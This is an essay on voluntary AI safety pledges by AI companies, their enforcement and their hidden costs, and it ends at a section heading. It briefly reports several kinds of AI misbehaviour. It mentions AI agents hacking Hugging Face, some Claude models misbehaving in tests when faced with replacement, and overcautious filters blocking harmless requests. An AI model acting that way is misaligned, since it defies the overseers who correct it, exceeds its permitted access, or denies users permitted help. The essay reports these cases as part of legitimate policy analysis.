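# Voluntary ethical commitments by AI companies and what they really cost

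## What AI companies have pledged and what holds them to it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have made many public promises about how they will test, protect and release their systems, at times when no law required these measures. Some promises come from one company, and others come from a group, usually after a government has called the companies' leaders to a meeting. The terms range from paying outsiders who find flaws to never releasing a model that proves too dangerous. Do these promises cost the companies anything?

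A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to do or not do something, made when no law requires it to. Laws bind companies whether or not they agree, and a court or an agency can punish a breach. Contracts do rest on agreement, but each side gives something in exchange and can sue if the other fails to deliver. A company that publicly promises to test its models carefully has usually made no contract, because nobody gave it anything in return. American courts make a narrow exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and lost by it, but an ordinary member of the public would struggle to show this about a testing pledge. A statement of values, such as "We put safety first", is weaker still because it names no particular act that anyone could check. Some of the pledge terms described below are hard to distinguish from statements of values.

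The cost of a pledge should be measured against a baseline, which is what the company would have done without it. If a developer spends $10 million testing a model and would have spent $9 million anyway (both figures are invented), the pledge adds $1 million. Similarly, a company has good reason to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even without a pledge, because anyone who copies them has the model. But a pledge to run long extra tests, or to leave a finished model unreleased, can add costs by tying up compute that would otherwise earn money. Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs models, and it is a leading AI company's largest expense.

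### Three shared pledges

Companies that formally join a shared pledge are called its signatories. The signatories of three such pledges include most of the leading developers of frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

| Pledge | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023, with additions in September 2023 and July 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; then Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI; then Apple |
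| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI; a few others later |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, with President Donald Trump |

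The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* of 2023 contain eight items. Signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with help from independent experts. The dangers include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. Signatories also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limits and its effects on society. Finally, they promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

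These items vary widely in how specific they are. Anyone can check whether a company published its report. It is much harder to say what would violate the eighth item, since a company that sells AI to hospitals arguably keeps it just by doing business. The security item is specific, but its standard depends on each company's existing practice, since signatories agree to protect unreleased weights the way they already protect their most valuable trade secrets.

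The pledge covers fewer models than the headlines suggested. The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, while the wording for companies that joined that September covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under both versions, a cheap model that is less powerful than the company's flagship is outside the pledge, however many people use it.

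No one was assigned to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the terms called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, and National Law Review described the commitments as not enforced by any government action. The Biden administration presented the arrangement as temporary. The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". A year later the administration was still collecting signatures, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced that Apple had signed. Outside researchers have since scored how well signatories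 complied.

The Seoul commitments came out of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. They repeat most of the 2023 practices, and each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework is a policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. It has to explain how the company will assess risks over a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and describe the measures that will keep risks below those thresholds. If no measures can do that, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

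That last term is the most demanding in any of the three pledges. It is also a conditional commitment, which takes effect only if a model reaches a certain threshold. Until a model comes near one, the promise to hold back costs the company nothing, though the testing and paperwork around it do cost money. Once a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to shelve something after spending heavily on the compute for it. Each company chooses its own thresholds, so it has a good deal of control over whether its models ever cross them. Some frameworks also contain an escape clause, which lets the company relax its promise in stated circumstances, such as when a rival goes ahead without similar safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates Seoul, is the best known of the frameworks.

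The newest pledge dates from a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, give its other name, "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and explain that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI. Its operative part is short. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes four "layers", each of which every signatory is to put in place:

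1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The areas of concern include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls should also stop models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that problems get fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
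4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversees them.

The design resembles the system for checking a listed company's accounts, with controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee. But it lacks two features that make financial audits effective: auditors of accounts apply standards that the company did not write, and shareholders can read their opinions. As reported in the press, the four points neither set a standard for "robust" controls nor call on companies to publish their auditors' findings. They also contain no risk thresholds and no promise to delay or withhold a model. In that respect, the 2026 document is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which five of its six corporate signatories, all but Nvidia, had already joined. It is stronger than the 2023 pledge on outside scrutiny,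 because it calls for an external check on a company's whole system of controls, while the 2023 pledge asked for independent experts in red-teaming. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier pledges but not this one.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The following Sunday he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear whether this fulfills his promise to name an overseer. The accord states that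 it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and its supporters and critics disagree about whether it makes such a law more likely or substitutes for it.

The definition of a pledge should include the word "public" because outsiders cannot hold a company to terms they have never read. For example, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House in early August and left with a new voluntary framework for frontier models, which the government did not publish.

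### What can hold a company to its word

Reputation is the most obvious pressure. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or find officials less willing to trust it next time, but only if someone notices the breach. The 2023 pledge made breaches a little easier to notice because it called for public reports. Under the 2026 accord, audit findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so a signatory could fail its audit without the public finding out.

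Staff see more than outsiders do, and skilled researchers are scarce. They can object internally, resign, or take what they know to the press, but it is doubtful how much this achieves. On the day of the White House meeting, the New York Times, citing company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* covers that report alongside the new promises of internal oversight. The employees were right, and the emails added to the company's embarrassment when they came out.

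Investors have conflicting interests in safety, because they lose money if a safety failure brings lawsuits or if a cautious company falls behind. Securities law gives them a remedy when a company misleads them about something important, so a promise repeated in a stock market filing carries more legal risk than the same words in a blog post. Companies respond by disclosing the danger. Duball reports that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its initial public offering. Such a warning protects the company from investors who might later complain that they weren't told, but it doesn't make the company more likely to keep a safety promise.

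California law has made part of the Seoul pledge mandatory. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though each company still writes its own. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A class action over the Hugging Face hack cites the Act, although the main claim that Duball describes is a breach of California's computer fraud statute.

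The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is the closest thing to a federal enforcer of these pledges. It enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect what they choose. This applies even if the company had no duty to make the claim, so a voluntary promise gains some legal force once a company advertises it and then breaks it.

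The classic case is Facebook, which in 2011 settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users. It paid no fine, because in most cases the agency cannot fine a company for a first deception. The agency can obtain an order and then penalise breaches of it, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its order. A company weighing a pledge may therefore face only a modest legal penalty the first time it breaks a promise, but a very large one the second time.

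Applying this to AI safety pledges would be harder. Facebook's users had a direct stake in who could see their data. The FTC would have to argue that people choose a chatbot partly because its maker promised red-teaming or a board committee, and the company would answer that hardly any customer has heard of either. Vague wording also helps the company, because whether it has "robust internal controls" is more open to argument than whether it published a promised report on every major model. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it is also in a much stronger position than one that breaks the promise while leaving it on its website.

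Most of the FTC's completed AI cases have concerned claims about what products can do. One of the cases it announced in 2024 was against a firm that had marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". As far as is publicly known, the FTC has never charged a company with breaking one of the three shared pledges. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

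In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. A subpoena is a demand for evidence rather than an accusation, so it does not show that either company broke a promise.

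## What a pledge adds to a company's costs

Penalties and embarrassment deter a company only if they would hurt more than keeping the promise would. The price of keeping it, measured against the baseline, is the added cost:

> Added cost = cost with the pledge − cost at the baseline

A company's accountants can work out what it spends on the work it pledged to do, but nobody can observe what it would have spent without the pledge. Estimates of that second figure usually start from what the company spent before it signed, which can be too high or too low. A company that expects to sign a pledge may begin the work early, which raises the baseline and understates the pledge's added cost. But AI companies are growing so fast that their safety spending would probably have risen without any pledge, in which case last year's budget is too low a baseline and overstates the added cost.

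### What the company pays for

The most visible expenses are testers' salaries, outside evaluators' fees, and the hours engineers spend answering testers and evaluators. For the largest developers these are modest sums. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its leading model, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on all staff and $4 billion on inference compute, which is used to answer users' requests. Ten more auditors would add little to these totals, but a pledge that took up even 5% of the inference compute would have cost $200 million over those five months.

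How much compute a pledge requires depends mainly on whether the work is ongoing. A company does most of its safety testing before it releases a model. Monitoring, in which software (often another AI model) checks what a model is doing while people use it, continues for as long as the model runs and requires more compute as use grows.

Delaying a new model costs a company only the extra profit that model would have brought in, because the old one keeps selling. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's revenue in those five months was about $6 billion, or $40 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, holding it back for 30 days would have cost $120 million in sales. The loss could be larger in a close race, since customers who switch to a rival's newer model may not come back. Companies seem to feel this pressure. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises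 to the White House*, published a year after the first signings, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This is one insider's account, but it suggests that someone at OpenAI thought a few more weeks of testing would be expensive.

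A company can lose customers by keeping some promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, notes that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The company was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a case like this, the company loses the profit on the contract, which is smaller than the headline value, plus any later business the contract would have led to. It may win some of this back from customers who like the refusal, though nobody has shown how much.

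A promise also takes away some of a company's freedom to change course. If a test turns out to be useless, or someone invents a cheaper safeguard, the company has to keep doing what it promised or explain why it stopped. That freedom is valuable in a field that changes every few months, so companies word their promises to keep some of it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that most of the twelve frameworks they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. The researchers acknowledge that this may be pragmatic while the science is unsettled.

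A company can also rewrite its promise later, and a promise it can loosen without anyone noticing does not restrict it much. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes and omitted 30% entirely. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu checked only part of it by hand, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

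### A worked example

Take a hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year on compute. It pledges to monitor its most capable models, which account for 30% of that compute, or $3 billion. Monitoring adds 20% to the cost of whatever it covers, so the bill comes to $600 million. But suppose the company would have done half of this monitoring anyway, to catch fraud and reassure business customers. The added cost is then $300 million, or 3% of the compute budget:

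> Added cost = compute budget × share covered × monitoring overhead × share that is new
>
> $10 billion × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = $300 million

A company and its critics could agree on the first three numbers and still disagree widely about how much the pledge adds to costs. The pledge adds $60 million if the company would have done 90% of the monitoring anyway, and the full $600 million if it would have done none. The company has a reason to say it would have done little of the monitoring anyway when it wants credit for its sacrifice, and most of it when it wants to assure investors that the pledge is affordable.

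The calculation also assumes that the company can buy more compute at the usual price. If it can't get more chips and has none to spare, monitoring takes them away from paying customers, and the cost is the lost sales. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI earned about $1.50 in revenue for every dollar of inference compute. At that rate, $300 million of diverted compute would have brought in $450 million. The loss would probably be lower, since a sensible company would cut its least profitable uses first.

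### Promises that may never come due

A conditional commitment has no fixed price. When the company signs, what matters is the expected cost:

> Expected added cost = probability of the trigger × added cost if triggered

Suppose a company promises to shelve any model that crosses a certain danger threshold. It estimates a 2% chance of this happening, and shelving the model would cost $5 billion (both numbers are hypothetical). The expected cost is $100 million, which a large developer can easily afford. Two years later, early tests suggest that the next model will probably cross the threshold, and the company raises its estimate to 80%. The promise hasn't changed, but its expected cost is now $4 billion.

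A company gets most of the praise for a pledge on the day it signs, but may not bear the cost until years later, under managers and investors who had no part in the decision. By then the praise is no longer a reason to keep the pledge, because breaking it would not undo the benefits the company has already received.

Two refinements lower the promise's expected cost further. First, a company might shelve a truly dangerous model anyway, for fear of lawsuits or out of conscience, so only costs it would not have borne without the promise count as added. Second, a company that cares only about money will break the promise if that costs less than keeping it. If breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost trust, such a company will accept that loss instead of the $5 billion cost of keeping it. The expected cost at signing was therefore only $20 million, or 2% of $1 billion. An escape clause lowers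 that figure further, because a company that uses one can say it has kept its word.

The chance that a company will have to act on its pledge can be very small, as the recent calls for a joint pause show. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals do not define what would trigger a pause or who would decide that it was over. There are decent reasons for such conditions, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival, but they also mean that the endorsement adds almost nothing to a company's costs today.

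### Costs that fall on other people

Others share the burden of a company's pledge. If the company raises prices to pay for monitoring, its customers cover some of the expense. When an overcautious filter blocks a harmless request, the user bears a loss that does not appear in the company's accounts. Delaying a model's release also delays any good it would have done.

A company's loss can also overstate what its pledge costs society. If a rival takes a contract that the company turned down, the rival's gain largely offsets the company's loss. The company's estimate of its own costs, even if honest, is therefore a poor guide to the cost to society.

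A pledge can raise costs even for smaller rivals that never signed it, because large customers and officials may come to expect whatever the leading companies have promised. A good safety test costs about the same to design whether the developer is large or small, so a hypothetical $20 million testing programme would take 0.2% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Smaller firms save some of this money when the leading companies publish their methods, since they can copy a test without paying to invent it.

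### Keeping the weights or keeping the service

The cost of an ethical promise can depend heavily on which version a company agrees to. One example is a promise about what happens to old AI models when a company replaces them. Users get attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old ones with new ones. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists two further concerns: some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when faced with replacement, and, more speculatively, models might have interests of their own. Someone who takes these concerns seriously could ask a company to store a copy of each old model, or to keep each one running.

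In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this "a small and low-cost first step", plausibly so. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Secure storage with backups costs more, but the company has to guard the weights of its current models anyway.

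In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but described it as "formalizing what I assume and hope they were doing already". If he is right, the added cost is close to zero. The promise still has some value, because Anthropic can no longer quietly delete an old model. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the promise would end if the company shut down, and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights.

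Keeping a large model in service requires a minimum number of processors just to hold it in memory, and the company pays for them even if few people use the model. It could load the model only when someone asks for it, but then the user has to wait. Engineers must also keep the old model working as the hardware and software around it change. Anthropic says the cost is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves. Mowshowitz thinks the company should keep its major models available in some form, even if access is slower or more expensive, but he admits that he does not know the cost to within an order of magnitude.

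The company may be paying to maintain something very few people use. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom cared a lot. But a company short of chips would understandably rather not reserve any for them.

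Anthropic has made one exception, keeping Claude Opus 3 available to paying users of its app, and to developers on request, after retiring the model in January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no promise to do the same for other models and gives cost as the reason. It also describes acting on models' preferences as worthwhile "at least when the cost of doing so is low".

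The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight models that the company has retired from its own platform since it made the promise, and 18 still in operation, not counting Opus 3. Keeping the other seven retired models running would have increased the number in service by more than a third. Instead, users have to move to newer models, usually with at least 60 days' notice, and researchers lose access to the old ones. The promise costs Anthropic very little when it doesn't include keeping models running, because users and researchers bear most of the burden of retirement.

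### What good compliance can hide

Companies that choose their own promises will tend to choose ones they can easily keep, like weight preservation. Political scientists debated a similar point about treaties in the 1990s. Several scholars had found that governments mostly honour their agreements even when there is little threat of punishment, and concluded that clearer wording, technical help and openness do more for compliance than enforcement does. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted this conclusion.

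They illustrated the problem with an imaginary school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than they used to, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her district's orchestras switched to easier music. Governments can do the same by signing treaties they would have complied with anyway.

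Downs and colleagues therefore proposed judging a treaty by its "depth of cooperation", or how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Added cost involves the same comparison, but measures money instead of behaviour.

The paper uses game theory to explain why shallow agreements are so common. If two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods, both gain by cutting their tariffs together, but each does even better by cheating while the other complies. The deeper the agreed cuts, the faster the reward for cheating grows. In the paper's numerical example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that cannot punish each other severely therefore have to settle for shallow agreements.

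The historical record gives this some support. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic nuclear weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it already stood. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol. As trade agreements grew more demanding, governments strengthened the penalties for violating them. The signatories of the exceptionally ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s broke it repeatedly. But the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened without those treaties. They also concede that their argument fails if governments' interests conflict less often than game theorists assume. They warn against treating the success of shallow agreements as evidence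 that deep ones would work equally well, though they don't think shallow agreements are bad.

AI companies are less able to enforce a pledge than the two countries are to enforce a tariff agreement. A country can punish cheating by raising its own tariffs, but if one developer skips its safety tests, a rival can hardly retaliate by skipping its own. With so little enforcement, we should expect companies to agree to shallow pledges and mostly keep them.

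### Scoring the 2023 pledge

The best test so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments of the 2023 pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to all 16 signatories, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time, a modest rate for yes-or-no questions. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the pledge's vague wording. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion.

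The average score was 52%, which does not suggest that the pledge was easy to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. The companies that scored well were mostly those whose business already fitted the terms. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%. Wang and colleagues also found that the first seven signatories did much better than the next eight, and suspect that those seven companies' existing practices were closer to what the pledge called for.

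The individual items give a rough idea of whether companies neglected the expensive ones. Wang and colleagues did not estimate costs, so the last column below is only a judgement based on what each task involves.

| Item | Average score | Likely cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 100% | Very low, since it doubles as advertising |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% | Very low |
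| Make AI-generated sound and images recognisable | 92% | Moderate, or nothing for companies that don't make them |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Low to moderate |
| Protect model weights | 17% | High |
| Share non-public information with government | 13% | Low to moderate |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% | Low |

The top of the table fits the theory well. Every company got credit for the information-sharing forum just by belonging to a consortium set up by the US government. Many got full marks for recognisable sound and images because they don't produce either. Weight security, probably the most expensive item here, also fits because it has one of the lowest scores.

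Cost explains the rest of the table less well. Helping citizens understand AI costs little, but no company got credit for it. Making AI output recognisable takes substantial engineering, yet the seven companies that produce sound or images averaged 84%. Cost may explain part of the pattern, but vague wording and strict marking could also explain much of it.

A low score on weight security also proves little. The eleven companies that scored zero may have guarded their weights poorly, or they may equally have guarded them well and told no one, because describing defences in detail helps people trying to get past them. The pledge called for public reporting on models' capabilities and risks, but not on security. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept promises for which they got no credit, and that the item made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.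 But the need for secrecy doesn't fully excuse the low scores, because at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators.

A good score can also mislead. In 2024, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the same pledge's terms, but often in a weak form. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. A narrow programme costs less than one that pays for every serious flaw, and it still arguably satisfies the pledge. Even a company that does everything properly may have planned to do so before it signed, so a score of 83% doesn't by itself show that the pledge added any cost. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show whether the pledge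 changed what they did.

Stelling and colleagues came closer to measuring depth by scoring the promises in companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The biggest gap between typical and best practice was in governance, which includes audits and who has the final say. Those measures mostly require staff and paperwork, so cost alone probably didn't stop the other companies from adopting them.

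The most recent scores are in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, for which seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also complained that leading developers had weakened their promises to pause, which Axios put in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades cover much more than compliance, including military work and whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a poor grade does not necessarily mean a broken promise. Three years after the first signatories promised to protect their model weights, outsiders still have no reliable figure for what any of them spends on it. The institute says it cannot assess this investment because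 companies rarely disclose it.

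## Why companies that already comply call a pledge reasonable

Because so few figures are published, outsiders often have to rely on what companies say about a pledge, and the companies that sign tend to speak well of it. They may be right about their own case, but the way pledges come about makes their approval almost inevitable.

A government needs companies' consent for a voluntary pledge, so it negotiates the terms with them, and any company can hold out against a term it dislikes. The terms that survive tend to resemble what the negotiating companies already do. The companies closest to that standard sign first because signing adds almost nothing to their costs, and when asked, they truthfully say the terms are reasonable.

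The 2023 White House pledge fits this account fairly well. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that the companies were very positive about it, but pointed out that they would be red-teaming their models before release anyway, and that several already published some information about them. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, looked at what the pledge left out. It had no rule on when a company should release model weights, although Meta had released the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and most of the other six companies were reluctant to do the same. It also didn't explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. Some gaps may have had technical causes, since AI-generated text is harder to label than AI-generated images. But any rule on open weights would have forced at least one signatory to change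 its business.

Counting only the companies that signed a pledge can greatly understate its average cost. In an invented example, five companies consider a pledge that would earn each of them goodwill worth $25 million. Keeping it would cost the first company nothing extra, and the others an extra $5 million, $20 million, $80 million and $200 million. The first three sign. If they answer a journalist truthfully, they will report an average cost of about $8 million, but the average for all five companies is $61 million.

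Some companies evidently sign pledges without being close to the standard. Apple, for example, signed the 2023 pledge and came last in Wang and colleagues' scoring. Such companies may intend to catch up, or they may expect that nobody will check.

### What a complier knows

The most innocent explanation for a signatory's approval is that it already does what the pledge requires and knows from experience that it is workable. A company that has had a published safety framework for two years can tell a sceptic that the work is possible, its engineers tolerate it and customers still buy the product.

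This is useful evidence, but a company that would have to change needs to know the cost of changing, and a company that already complies may have paid that cost years ago. It may have built its testing tools gradually, when its models were smaller and delays mattered less. Its business may also be different. A company that runs its models on its own servers can monitor how people use them by adding software. A company that gives away its weights can't do this, because other people run the model on their own machines. To keep a pledge to monitor all use, it would have to stop releasing weights. The first company is right that monitoring is affordable for it, but its experience is of very little use in estimating what the pledge would cost the second.

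Outsiders would learn more by asking a company that already complies what it spent to meet the standard, how long that took and what it gave up. The answers would help a company that doesn't yet meet the standard to budget for the change.

### Why the same terms look fairer from one side

People also tend to think whatever suits them is fair, often without noticing. In a 1979 experiment, Messick and Sentis asked people how much someone should earn for ten hours' work if someone else got $25 for seven. The answers averaged $35.24 among people who imagined they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 among those who imagined the other person had.

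In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review experiments that they and their colleagues ran on this bias. Two people negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Both read the same 27 pages of material from a real case, and they know that a judge has read it too and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each of them guesses the award, with a small reward for accuracy, and says what settlement would be fair. They then have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal costs each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they don't settle in time, the driver pays the judge's award of $30,560. The money is mostly pretend. In one version, $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the players.

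The players had identical information and a reason to guess accurately, yet the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants' on average. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

That result alone doesn't show that the bias causes disputes, because stubborn people might both make extreme guesses and refuse to settle. The researchers therefore varied when the players learned which side they were on. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Of the pairs who knew their roles first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them later. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people weigh the evidence selectively once they know which side they are on.

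The true effect may be smaller than these numbers. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers and found that knowing the roles first again reduced settlements, but by much less than in the original. One of its statistical analyses even favoured no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful. Legal training doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students made self-serving judgements of fairness when they represented one side.

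Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side had some freedom to choose which other school districts to treat as comparable, and the researchers found a self-serving bias related to breakdowns in negotiations. An AI company has the same freedom to choose a comparison, and its safety work will look generous next to its least careful rival's but meagre next to a nuclear power station's.

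In a follow-up experiment, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a remedy. They had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the same case, but first asked the students in 23 of those pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the plaintiff's and defendant's guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it to affect their opponent but not themselves.

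Nobody has run these experiments on AI pledges, and a company assessing a pledge isn't bargaining with one opponent over a fixed sum and can consult its accountants. But "reasonable" is vague enough to allow selective reading, and a company that already complies has good reason to interpret it in the pledge's favor. If the remedy carries over, a signatory's opinion would be more credible if the signatory also listed reasons a competitor might find the same terms expensive.

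### Rules that cost rivals more

A company may also support a standard because it expects competitors to pay more for it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose that a new testing rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost of serving each customer and $10 to each small firm's (the numbers are invented). The small firms cut back or charge more, and the market price rises by $4. The dominant firm now earns $3 more from each customer it keeps. At its original level of sales, the rule is profitable for it if:

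> Rise in the market price > rise in the dominant firm's average cost

The dominant firm can gain without driving anyone out of business or losing money first, as it would in a price war. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals while costing the dominant firm practically nothing. How much the firm gains depends on how willing customers are to pay more. If they would rather go without, the price cannot rise and the scheme fails.

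Sincere and self-interested people often support the same rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, gave this alliance its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He observed that Baptists support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers support them because they sell more when the shops are shut. He had begun his career assuming that costly regulations were mistakes, and was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would get rid of them. One of his older examples is particularly close to the AI case. London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to have the dimensions of London cloth, so those who already made it that way had nothing to change.

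This explanation works better for laws than for pledges. A rival can avoid the costs of a pledge by refusing to sign it, unless customers or officials start to expect the same from everyone. Economists also disagree about how often the strategy succeeds. In a later FTC working paper, Coate and Kleit accepted that it was valid in theory, but found that it didn't fit the facts of two well-known cases and concluded that its practical uses were "extremely limited". In AI, customers who can switch to a free open-weight model will limit how far prices can rise. A company can also profit from a rule it sincerely believes in, so showing that it stands to gain doesn't reveal its motive.

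### Anthropic and SB 53

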